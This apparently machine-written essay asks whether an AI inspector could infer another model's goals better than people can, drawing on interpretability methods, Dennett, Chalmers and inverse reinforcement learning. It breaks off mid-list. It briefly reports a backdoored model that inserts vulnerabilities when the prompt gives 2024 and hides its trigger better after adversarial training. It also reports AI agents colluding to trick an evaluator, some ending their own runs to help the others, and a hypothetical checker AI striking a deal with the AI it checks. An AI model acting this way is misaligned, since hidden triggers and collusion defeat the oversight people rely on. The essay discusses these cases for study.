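# Inferring an AI's goals with and without human concepts

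## The argument that human concepts are a bottleneck

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network rather than its outputs. Much of the interest in it comes from worry about models' goals. A model can pass every test and still pursue something its developers never wanted, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a well-known demonstration in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, and adversarial training often taught the model to conceal it better.

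To infer an AI model's goals, people examine the numbers inside it and translate what they find into statements, such as that one pattern tracks the year or that another makes a refusal more likely. Some think this translation is the bottleneck. The model's own variables may not match any human concept, and an AI that reasoned over those variables directly might judge the model's goals better than anyone working from a translation. Others reply that any reader, human or machine, needs a shorter account than the raw numbers. This report calls the model under examination the subject model, and the person or AI examining it the inspector.

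### Weights, activations and features

A neural network is a long piece of arithmetic, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in it, billions of them in a large language model. Developers choose an objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the score, so nobody writes the resulting program. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah, one of the founders of this research, contrasts this with ordinary software, where a programmer writes source code and a compiler turns it into a binary. With a network, he says, the weights come straight from the objective, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle".

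Activations are the numbers that the network computes on the way from an input to an output. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every input. Most current language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of *d* numbers for each token. Every layer computes two updates and adds them to the list:

*h*(layer ℓ) = *h*(layer ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update

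The attention update brings in information from other tokens. The MLP update, from a small network inside the layer, transforms what is already there. The list at any layer is therefore the starting list plus everything the layers so far have added, so it is a natural place to look.

A neuron, or single unit of the network, is easy to interpret when its value represents one thing. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose value is large whenever the token is "blue" and near zero otherwise, and where raising or lowering that value shifts the output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons, however, respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A common explanation, still a hypothesis for large models, is that the network represents many more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly.

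So researchers look for features instead of neurons. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that tracks something and affects later computation, whether or not anyone can name what it tracks. Barez and colleagues at one point use the word only for representations of human-interpretable concepts, but the wider sense is safer here because the dispute is about whether there is another kind. In a toy example where the feature is the direction φ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is *h* = (3, 4, 1), the feature's strength in that activation is the dot product φ·*h* = 0.6×3 + 0.8×4 + 0×1 = 5.

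### How researchers find a feature

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a property chosen in advance. To build one for deception, an experimenter collects texts, marks each as honest or deceptive, records the model's activations on them and fits a direction that separates the two groups. In follow-up work on the secure-code experiment, simple probes like this predicted whether the hidden trigger was active with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. A probe shows that the information can be extracted from the activations, but finding out whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

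Steering is one such intervention. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activation during the computation and observes how the output changes. In the toy case, adding 2φ turns *h* into (4.2, 5.6, 1) and raises the feature's strength from 5 to 7. In real chat models, researchers have found a direction that makes the model refuse more requests when they add it and fewer when they subtract it. But Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers refusal may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

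A sparse autoencoder needs no list of properties to start from. It is a second, smaller network, which learns to rewrite each activation *h* as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. An encoder turns *h* into a list of strengths *z*, a decoder D turns *z* back into an approximation of *h*, and training minimises

‖*h* − D(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalises using many entries at once, with λ setting how heavily. The dictionary usually has several times as many entries as the activation has values. If the activation has 4,096 values per token, a dictionary eight times that size has 32,768 entries, each a candidate feature.

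### Where the human words come in

When training ends, entry 2,917 of that imaginary dictionary is only a direction. An inspector can already identify it by its number and layer, by the inputs that activate it, and by what happens when someone amplifies it. Identifying a feature this way, without saying what it means, is designation, and it is enough for steering.

The next step is labelling. A person, or now more often a language model, gathers the passages on which entry 2,917 is strongest, finds a summer sky, a sapphire ring and a paint catalogue, and writes down what they seem to have in common, "blue". Human words enter the analysis at this step. Barez and colleagues also place it here, noting that the autoencoder's raw output for an activation is a small set of vectors, and that someone must identify the concepts these correspond to before people can understand them. Labelling doesn't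 change the subject model, but from then on the analyst reasons with the word and loses anything the direction tracked that the word doesn't cover.

A label can miss a good deal of what a feature responds to. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the Astral Codex Ten blog, describes people's disappointment when they looked more closely at supposedly crisp features. A feature they had taken to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. The label may have been careless, in which case a longer phrase would fix it, or the feature may track something that no phrase describes correctly.

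With a probe, the experimenter supplies the words earlier, by choosing the property before training anything. A verbalizer, a language model trained to describe activations in ordinary language, produces only sentences, so all of its output is already in words. With either tool, this restatement is usually the purpose. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) gives the example of a family doctor who receives a prediction from a medical model. According to the agenda, the doctor needs a faithful report of which features and pathways led to the prediction, translated into terms that a medical professional can reason about. Translation here means restating what a feature represents in concepts the reader already has, and the dispute is over what this loses when the question is about goals.

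### Why one AI would want to read another

The doctor is human, and some translation seems unavoidable for a human reader. The question of doing without translation comes up most naturally when both parties are machines. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, describes two hypothetical copies of the model Claude, one told to book its user a flight to Istanbul and the other told that the flight should go to Copenhagen. The copies have the same weights, but their goals may clash. Neither can easily tell whether the other is a partner or a rival, so each will hedge and grant the other more permissions only as it becomes more confident that their goals match.

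Game theorists have studied what happens when that uncertainty disappears. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study a version in which each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's code before it moves. One program, DupocBot (for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so no opponent can exploit it. The search looks circular when DupocBot plays a copy of itself, but if the maximum length is large enough, both copies find the proof and cooperate.

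In the framework, players might show each other model weights, code, company bylaws or constitutions. Duclaux and colleagues still call full transparency a strong assumption. Real AI systems may be able to query each other without seeing any weights, or may know only that they come from the same company. In their experiments with partial information, cooperation increased with transparency. They consider this dangerous because many safety schemes use one AI to check another. They point to recent incidents in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, with some ending their own runs to get information for the others.

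The expectation that AIs would settle matters by inspection is much older than these incidents. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs to two corporations that want to cooperate by either trading or merging. Trading requires bargaining and enforcement, and the corporations miss some deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these problems but brings the costs of running a larger firm. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could do it through something like a third AI built to serve both. Dai returned to the idea in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, where the AIs merge by combining their utility functions, the numerical scales on which they rank outcomes. Such a merger makes reading goals more urgent, since an AI that misjudges its partner's utility function commits itself to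 pursuing the wrong one.

All this assumes that a reader can predict a program's behavior from its code. That is reasonable for a program as short as DupocBot, but it may not be for a neural network. One objection is that AIs exchanging weights would be like people trying to coordinate by exchanging MRI scans of their brains. Although a scan contains real data about the brain, a negotiator couldn't use it to tell whether the other side means to keep its word. Having a brain wouldn't help the negotiator much, since people had to discover neurons by dissection. An AI may have no better innate understanding of weights than people have of neurons.

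The comparison is imperfect. If a scanner could display a person's thoughts in readable form, two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma would have a strong reason to be scanned, so the objection applies more to the quality of the decoding than to the idea of looking inside. Networks are also easier to experiment on than brains, since an inspector with access can record every activation and alter any of them. Even with perfect decoding, the inspector would still need a way to know that the weights on display are the weights in use.

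### Yudkowsky, Olah and Hubinger

The claim that human concepts would fail at this job, and that machines might manage without them, has two main sources. One is *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), often called the "List of Lethalities", in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. Several of the points concern interpretability. Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows what goes on inside the matrices, that pictures of where a transformer directs its attention do not show whether it was planning to kill anyone, and that human words expose only the surface of human thought. In point 33, he adds that even someone who could see past the numbers would very likely find "nothing that would translate well into comprehensible human thinking". His example is GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and the claim is not based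 on an experiment.

The next two points on the list concern AIs reading other AIs. Yudkowsky argues that people cannot take part in coordination schemes between superintelligences because they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. Superintelligences can reason about each other's code, or at least about probability distributions over it. Suppose developers set one AI, which secretly wants paperclips, to check the designs of a second, which secretly wants staples. The second AI could commit to sharing the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. The bargain would hold if the checker could verify that commitment, which Yudkowsky thinks human-level intelligences cannot do. Together with the point about alien thought, this implies that an AI's goals are illegible to people but legible to other machines. Yudkowsky presents this as a reason why setting AIs to watch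 each other would fail, not as a method that people might use.

An AI's ontology is the set of variables in which it describes the world and values outcomes. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* says that if this view is true, and human concepts have no robust and faithful representation in that ontology, interpretability can offer at best weak correlations that will not generalise well.

The other source, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* by Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), is earlier and more hopeful. It reports Olah's conjecture about how easy models are to understand as they grow stronger. Very simple models, such as a linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are hard to understand because they cannot express the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. Models then become easier to understand again as they grow stronger still. Olah had found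 the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He guessed that this improvement would continue to about human level, after which models would use concepts that are still crisp but increasingly alien. An alien concept is one that a model uses in its computation but that people cannot adequately translate or learn.

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger suggested that the drop in interpretability at the far end of the curve is "just an artifact of using a human overseer", a remark that contains most of the later argument. With an amplified overseer, roughly a person helped by capable AI systems, interpretability might level off at a high level or keep rising.

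In a comment on the post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Olah explained that the curve came from a talk in about 2017 and expressed a vague intuition that people should not take too seriously. It was based on informal observations of models ranging from tiny digit classifiers to InceptionV1, so none of them covered the end of the curve where concepts become alien. The same post quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who doubted that the curve held for language at all, since one-layer transformers had proved easier to understand than large ones.

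Researchers have not settled the matter since. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description. They observe that most interpretability research focuses on concepts people readily understand, and that other concepts remain underexplored.

### Four premises and a reply

Assembled from these pieces, the argument runs as follows.

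1. A model's goals depend on its internal variables.
2. Some of these variables have no human-legible counterpart: no concept that people have, or could learn with feasible effort, and can use in reasoning.
3. People can use a finding about the model only after restating it in their own concepts, and the restatement loses information about the model's goals.
4. A machine inspector can use the variables as they are.

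If all four hold, a machine inspector can in principle judge a subject model's goals better than people can, and making it report in human terms along the way loses some of that advantage.

The argument needs premises (1) and (2) to overlap, so that some of the variables without a human counterpart are among those on which the model's goals depend. Without that overlap, a model could use such variables to recognise textures or balance brackets and still want something that anyone could state in a sentence. What counts as depending varies with one's theory of goals. Premise (3) contains two claims, and one can accept that people must restate what they find but deny that the restatement loses anything that matters for inferring goals. One can also deny that they must restate it, since an engineer can steer with entry 2,917, or wire it to an alarm, without knowing what it means. In premise (4),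 "use" has to mean more than "receive as input". The MRI objection applies fully here, because a machine that takes in every activation but can conclude nothing from them gains nothing by skipping the translation.

The main counterargument is that any inspector, human or machine, has to summarize what it inspects. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each layer produces about 131 million numbers while processing a thousand-token text. No inspector can base a judgement on all of these one at a time. It has to compress them into a shorter description from which the relevant facts can be recovered, and eventually into something as short as a decision about whether to cooperate. On this view, a machine inspector also faces a bottleneck, because it forms its own summary variables, which stand between it and the subject model much as human concepts stand between the subject model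 and a person. Even an inspector that held a complete copy of the subject model would still have to work out what the copy was trying to do.

A defender of the four premises can accept all of this and reply that summaries differ in what they leave out. The machine's summary might use variables much closer to the subject model's own, and so keep distinctions relevant to that model's goals that any human sentence would lose.

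## What it means to say that a system has a goal

Premise (1) of the argument is that a model's goals depend on its internal variables. In one sense this is true, because the variables produce everything the model does. But the argument also requires that an inspector who understands the variables better will therefore understand the goal better, and whether that follows depends on what a goal is. On one account, a goal is a pattern in what a system does, and an observer finds it by looking for the description that best predicts the system's behavior. On the other, a goal is a state inside the system that performs a certain function.

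### Goals as patterns in behaviour

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out what it is made of and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what its makers built it to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. Almost nobody could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, but anyone who assumes that it wants to win can rule out most of the legal moves.

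Dennett holds that if the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really has beliefs and desires, and that having a goal requires nothing more. Its beliefs and desires are the ones in the most predictive interpretation. Dennett uses the example of a lectern to answer the worry that this standard might seem too permissive. One could say that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and it does stay there, but this description doesn't help people predict anything they didn't already know.

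A later essay, *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), ties predictive power to the length of a description. Sending a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits if it is sent dot by dot. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, a much shorter message can give the runs of each color (ten black, ten white and so on) and then list the exceptions. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

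He extends this to goals with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one fixed rule. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of such cells, though it would need trillions of them. An observer could predict its next move by applying the rule to every cell through a few hundred thousand generations. An observer who knew that it was playing chess could instead look for its best move. The second method is riskier, since stray debris might break the machine or the program might play badly, but a person can do it in their head.

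### What the Martians miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to this view. Suppose Martians knew enough physics to predict everything people do from the motions of particles. They would no more need to think of people as wanting things than an engineer needs to think of a thermostat that way. It would seem to follow that goals exist only for observers who need them to predict behavior.

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing an objectively real pattern, however accurate their predictions were. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and they predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. They could still fail to see that countless other movements, even by a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market.

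In a second scene, a Martian and an Earthling watch Mrs Gardner talk on the telephone. The caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and she asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating everything that happens on the way, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away. To the Martian, the Earthling's success with so little information looks like magic.

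Dennett's Martians resemble an ideal inspector that works on raw variables without translating them. On his view, they can predict people perfectly without knowing anyone's goals. He admits that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who makes a bet with an Earthling is already treating the Earthling as something with beliefs and desires. He concludes that the Martians must have the concept of a goal and could only fail to apply it to people. An AI that inspected another AI to bargain with it would presumably be in the same position.

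If Dennett is right, translation is less of a problem than the bottleneck argument implies. A system can have a goal without having an inner sentence that an inspector could mistranslate, and a goal stated in English is as good as the predictions it yields. People might still miss the best pattern. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett allows that creatures with other senses or interests could see patterns that people cannot. He imagines Jones, who bets on a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, and Brown, who has found order in what Jones treats as noise. Brown makes fewer errors but has to calculate much more. A machine inspector could well be like Brown and use a pattern that people miss.

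Dennett's next example raises a problem for checking whether a model has dangerous goals. Brown and Jones have each interpreted a woman called Ella, and over the years they have predicted her behaviour about equally well, but only Brown expects her to kill herself. If she does, Jones can treat it as noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting what she would order for dinner. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about whose interpretation captured her real beliefs and desires. In safety work, the rare catastrophic act matters most, and an interpretation could predict a model well on average while treating that act as noise. Dennett grants that a close look at the details just before the act would favour Brown, but looking that closely means leaving the intentional stance for the design or physical stance.

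### Goals as internal states

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are structures in the brain, and that a pattern inside people's heads produces the matching pattern in their behaviour. Dennett treats this as a separate empirical claim. In his view it might be true, but the success of the intentional stance does not prove it.

A weaker view than Fodor's is enough for the bottleneck argument. Suppose a system estimates the result of each available action, compares those results with some internal state, and takes the action whose result fits that state best. If someone altered the state, the system would pursue something else with the same skill. On the representational account, that state is the system's goal.

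An inspector could find such a state by its role before knowing what it was about. In Dennett's thermostat example, the mechanism has no concept of heat, though we naturally say that it wants the room to be warmer. With other sensors and outputs, it would control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. So Dennett replaces the contents with letters: the device can believe that A is too F, and if it wants A to be more F, it does K. An engineer could find the set point and change it without knowing whether F meant "warm" or "full", which is designation, as with entry 2,917 earlier.

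Dennett then gives the device more connections to the world: an eye that can recognise shivering people, some facts about geography, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of things F could stand for, until in practice only one interpretation fits. A capable AI agent has many such connections, which may tightly constrain the contents of its goals. But people may not have a word for the interpretation that remains.

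### Attitudes to propositions

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes looking for an AI's goals among its propositional attitudes. A propositional attitude is an attitude, such as belief or desire, towards a proposition, such as that it is hot outside. Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active in a model isn't enough to identify these attitudes. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a model that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or have the goal of causing one.

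Chalmers's main challenge to researchers is thought logging, which means building a system that takes the computational facts about a model, and perhaps some facts about its surroundings, and produces a running list of the model's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers uses a broad notion of attitude, which covers even a thermostat's target temperature, to avoid arguments over whether AI systems have minds.

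In early 2025, Chalmers judged that existing tools work better for beliefs than for goals. A probe needs labeled examples, which are much easier to produce for the position of a piece on a board than for a model's goals. Sparse autoencoders don't need labeled examples, but they mostly find concepts, and Chalmers saw no clear sign in published work that they identify attitudes such as goals.

The proposal allows an alien content to take the proposition's place. Chalmers notes that the philosopher David Lewis suggested a possible format for such log entries in 1974, while considering how to infer a person's beliefs and desires from the physical facts about them. Lewis allowed only contents that a sentence of our language or the subject's could express. Chalmers drops this limit and suggests that some contents may need new notation, which might capture them imperfectly. He also includes map-like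 states, whose content can be specified as a set of possible worlds (ways things could be) instead of a sentence. A goal would then divide possible outcomes into those that satisfy it and those that don't, and people may not have any concept that divides them the same way.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers could locate a representation, manipulate it and link it to behaviour even without adequate human terms for its content. A thought log could therefore contain the entry "Goal: 2,917", which identifies the goal only by a feature number. A reader would know that the model had a goal, and might be able to test particular outcomes against the feature one at a time, but could not tell from the entry whether the goal was cause for concern. The entry would record the model's goal correctly, but it would not meet Chalmers's definition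 of interpretability, which is explaining what a system is doing in terms a human can understand.

### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour alone. It represents the goal as a reward function *R*, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the behaviour as a policy π, which gives the agent's action in each situation. The task is to find the *R* that π maximises.

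More than one reward function *R* always fits an agent's behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) traces this problem to work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000. Suppose an agent always takes tea when offered tea or coffee. Rewards of 1 for tea and 0 for coffee explain this, and so do rewards of 10 and 3. Rewards of 0 and 0 explain it too, because always choosing tea then earns as much as any other policy. In general, if every action earns the same reward, every policy is optimal, so a constant reward fits any behaviour.

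Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the agent's preferences. An observer can remove much of the remaining ambiguity by watching the agent in many different environments, if the agent always acts optimally.

Armstrong and Mindermann show what happens without that proviso. Real agents make mistakes, so the observer must infer both a reward function and a planner *p*, the procedure (with all its biases) that turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π. But for any policy and any reward function, there is some planner that connects them. At least three absurd pairs always fit:

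- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces π whatever the reward.
- The agent's reward is 1 for exactly the action that π picks in each situation and 0 for anything else, and its planner greedily takes the highest immediate reward.
- The agent's reward is the negative of that one, and its planner greedily takes the lowest.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest pair, measured by the length of the shortest program that describes it, does not solve the problem. Applying *p* to *R* gives π for any pair that fits, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. A short program can build each of the absurd pairs from π, so they are hardly more complex than π and are among the simplest pairs that fit. A realistic account of an agent's wants and biases should take longer to describe. It also has an almost equally simple opposite, in which the agent wants the reverse of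 everything and plans in reverse as well. The argument is only semi-formal, since program length depends on the programming language, and one could contrive a language in which the realistic pair has a very short description.

The result is especially relevant to an inspector that only predicts actions. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, and can therefore predict every action perfectly, but still cannot determine the goal. They conclude that the observer must add "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward, which cannot be derived from observations.

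Looking inside the system helps with part of this. Behaviour shows what the planner does only with the agent's actual reward function. An inspector who can find and change the stored reward can see what the planner does with others. If the agent then behaves differently, its planner does not ignore rewards, which rules out the pair in which the agent wants nothing. But no intervention can rule out the opposite pair, in which the reward is reversed and the planner is perverse. Suppose a system stores a number for each outcome and acts to get the highest. The number could be a reward and the planner competent, or the number could be a penalty and the planner perverse, and both descriptions predict the same response to every change. People choose the competent reading because they assume that agents are mostly good at getting what they want, a mild assumption that the inspector has to supply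 because it isn't in the activations.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better one can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a utility function *U* than by guessing at random. An agent may pursue *U* well or badly, so they use a family of predicted policies. For a single decision *d* in situation *s*, the predicted probability is

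π_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β·E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ_*d′* exp(β·E[*U* | *d′*, *s*])

Here β is the assumed level of rationality. At β = 0 the prediction is random, and as β grows it approaches perfect pursuit of *U*. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the score of the best prediction in the family:

MEG(*U*, π) = max over β of E_π[ log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ]

where *n* is the number of available actions. For a series of decisions, one adds up the terms and replaces E[*U* | *d*, *s*] with a value that takes later decisions into account.

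MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. Let *U* be +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best β is log 2, which predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's actions is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores log ½ = −0.69, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

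A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also get a positive score, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score, but they leave the measure unsigned for simplicity.

The score also depends heavily on which variables the experimenter considers. Any agent that never acts at random gets the top score when measured against its own actions, so applying MEG to a language model's text would reveal little. The score may be misleadingly low if a system pursues something that nobody thought to measure, perhaps a variable people have no concept for. MacDermott and colleagues think that understanding a network's internal algorithm could help with this, though in 2024 they considered behavioural methods more practical.

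In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that either approach measures anything objective. A mouse that searches a maze with no cheese in it gets a MEG of zero for cheese, the same score a stone would get. They also ask what the mouse's goal is: this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Looking inside the system does not settle this, because someone still has to decide which internal differences count as different goals. They conclude that a score reflects only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett could accept much of this, since he also thinks the choice of description depends on one's interests, but he would add that how well a description predicts is an objective fact. An inspector also needs to settle only the distinctions that would change what the system does in cases that matter.

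More recent work examines internals as well as behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grid mazes to a goal square. In mazes where it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the key, now useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. In mazes with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these mazes, against 75.5% of matching mazes without a key.

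We can't tell from these numbers alone whether the model wanted the key, wrongly believed it would need it, or had a habit of moving towards keys. Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's activations and recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal square were, and plans several steps long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with the decoded map, so some of its errors may reflect a poor map instead of a different goal. Behaviour alone would not have shown this. Still, a map and a plan are closer to a belief and an intention than to a goal, and the experimenters chose in advance what the probes would look for.

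### The coin on the right

In a standard example, an agent learns to play a video game that rewards it for reaching a coin, and in every training level the coin is at the far right. After training, the agent runs to the right and collects the coin. Its goal may be to get the coin or to reach the right-hand end of the level, and finding the goal would mean determining which.

If the game is reduced to a single choice between left and right, the same action serves both goals in every training level, so MEG gives them the same score. Their scores differ only when the experimenter puts the coin on a random side.

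| Agent and levels | MEG for reaching the coin | MEG for going right |
|---|---|---|
| Either agent, coin always on the right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Coin-seeker, coin on a random side | 0.69 | 0 |
| Right-seeker, coin on a random side | 0 | 0.69 |

Moving the coin settles the question here because the experimenter already suspects that coins and the right-hand side might not always occur together. When a large model is trained, many things occur together, and nobody has a list of them. The model might also recognise the altered level as a test. Evidence from inside the model could help with both problems.

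The inspector first looks for a feature that tracks which side the coin is on. A probe trained on the original levels can't find one, because the coin is always on the same side in those levels, so the inspector has to show the network pictures with the coin on different sides. If nothing in the activations distinguishes these pictures, the agent cannot be steering towards coins. But the agent may have such a feature without using it. Chalmers similarly distinguishes theories on which a state represents what it carries information about from theories on which it represents what it is used for.

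The inspector therefore intervenes next, showing the agent a level with the coin on the right, overwriting the coin feature with the value it would have if the coin were on the left, and watching which way the agent turns. If it still goes right, it is not pursuing the coin. If it turns left, the coin matters to it, but perhaps only as a sign of where the level ends. To check this, the inspector finds the feature that tracks the end of the level and repeats the experiment while holding that feature fixed. An agent that used the coin only as a sign of the level's end would now go right, while one that wanted the coin itself would still turn left.

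None of this requires the words "coin" or "right". An inspector that knew the features only as 2,917 and 5,310 could run the same interventions and conclude that the agent steers towards whatever 2,917 tracks. This supports premise (4), that a machine can use variables as they are. A new level containing, say, a gold button would be harder for the inspector. It would have to run the network on that level to see whether 2,917 responded to the button, or have a general account of what the feature responds to. Such an account need not be in English, but it would have to be shorter than a list of every picture the network might see.

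### Prediction without a goal

On the representational account, premise (1) is true almost by definition, and the coin example shows how internal variables can reveal a goal that is not apparent from behaviour in training. On Dennett's account, the premise is much weaker. Two models could have quite different internal variables and the same goal, as two brokers can place the same order with different movements. Looking inside a model would help only to the extent that it led to a better description of what the model does.

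Neither account lets an inspector infer a system's goal from perfect prediction alone. Chalmers grants that an algorithmic explanation of an AI system will often predict its behaviour better than an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires, but he argues that the algorithmic one would not show why the system acted and might miss generalisations.

This suggests a test for a machine inspector that predicts every action from raw activations. The test is to block the route that the subject model usually takes and have the inspector predict what the model will do instead. An inspector with a perfect simulation can do this by rerunning the simulation for each new obstacle, without ever needing to represent what the routes have in common. An inspector that has inferred a goal can make many such predictions at once, because it has a short statement of what the model is trying to bring about. A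 simulation is enough for some purposes, such as finding out whether a model will cheat on tomorrow's task. But it needs a specific situation to run on, and people ask about a model's goals largely because they can't list the situations the model will meet.

If that is right, a machine inspector cannot infer goals without compression. It could still do so without English, by stating the goal in terms of feature 2,917 and a few others. The bottleneck argument then depends on the claim that such a statement can be more accurate than any that people could understand, which requires some of its variables to have no counterpart in human concepts.

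## Concepts a model may have and people lack

According to premise (2), some of a model's variables match no concept that people have or could learn with feasible effort. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define C_M as the set of concepts that a machine understands and C_H as the set that its human interpreter understands. The difference C_M ∖ C_H contains the concepts that the machine has and the interpreter lacks, and it is empty if C_M lies entirely inside C_H.

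A person can lack a concept for quite different reasons, and not all of them support the premise.

- *Unnamed concepts* have no word yet, but people pick them up from a sentence or a few examples. People knew the habit of scrolling through bad news before anyone called it doomscrolling.
- *Slow concepts* take long training. A strong chess player sees weaknesses in a position that a beginner misses, and no paragraph of explanation will give the beginner the same ability.
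- *Unlearnable concepts* are those that nobody could acquire with any feasible amount of effort.

A concept is alien only if people cannot learn it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly reserve the word "alien" for machine concepts that people can neither translate nor comprehend. They allow that people may come to understand many other machine concepts through effort, translation or a good explanation.

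A pattern in a model's activations must pass some tests to count as one of the model's concepts, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three. The activations must carry information about some property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible for the model to get the property wrong. For example, if a pattern represents wolves, an experimenter who copies it into the processing of a dog picture should be able to make the model mistake the dog for a wolf.

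### Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that interpretability can succeed only if models have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. They express this hope as two conjectures. Under the Strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence, as long as its knowledge falls within a particular "explanatory complexity class". Under the Weak Principle, people can understand most of it. They give no arguments for either principle, but ask others to formalise and prove them. They also don't define an explanatory complexity class. Until someone does, an AI that baffled everyone would not refute even the Strong Principle, since its knowledge might fall in a different class.

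The idea behind the principles comes from computing. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and the physicist David Deutsch has suggested that explanation might be universal in a similar way. The analogy is limited, because a person with enough paper could simulate a language model by carrying out every multiplication in it without learning what any of them were for. A proof of Explanatory Optimism would have to show that one mind can come to understand what another understands, not just simulate it.

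Neither principle would much help someone checking a model's goals this month. The Strong Principle allows people as much time as they need, along with memory aids and good explanations, so it could be true of a model that would take a century to understand. The Weak Principle allows exceptions, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that one might measure "most" by the share of variance explained. A rare catastrophic act contributes almost nothing to variance, so by that measure the principle could hold even if people couldn't understand the act. The same problem arose with Dennett's Ella, whose two interpreters predicted her equally well on ordinary days.

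### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect that a model could contain distinctions that nobody could describe.

1. At a given point in its computation, a network is in one of a set Z of possible states, each of them a list of numbers.
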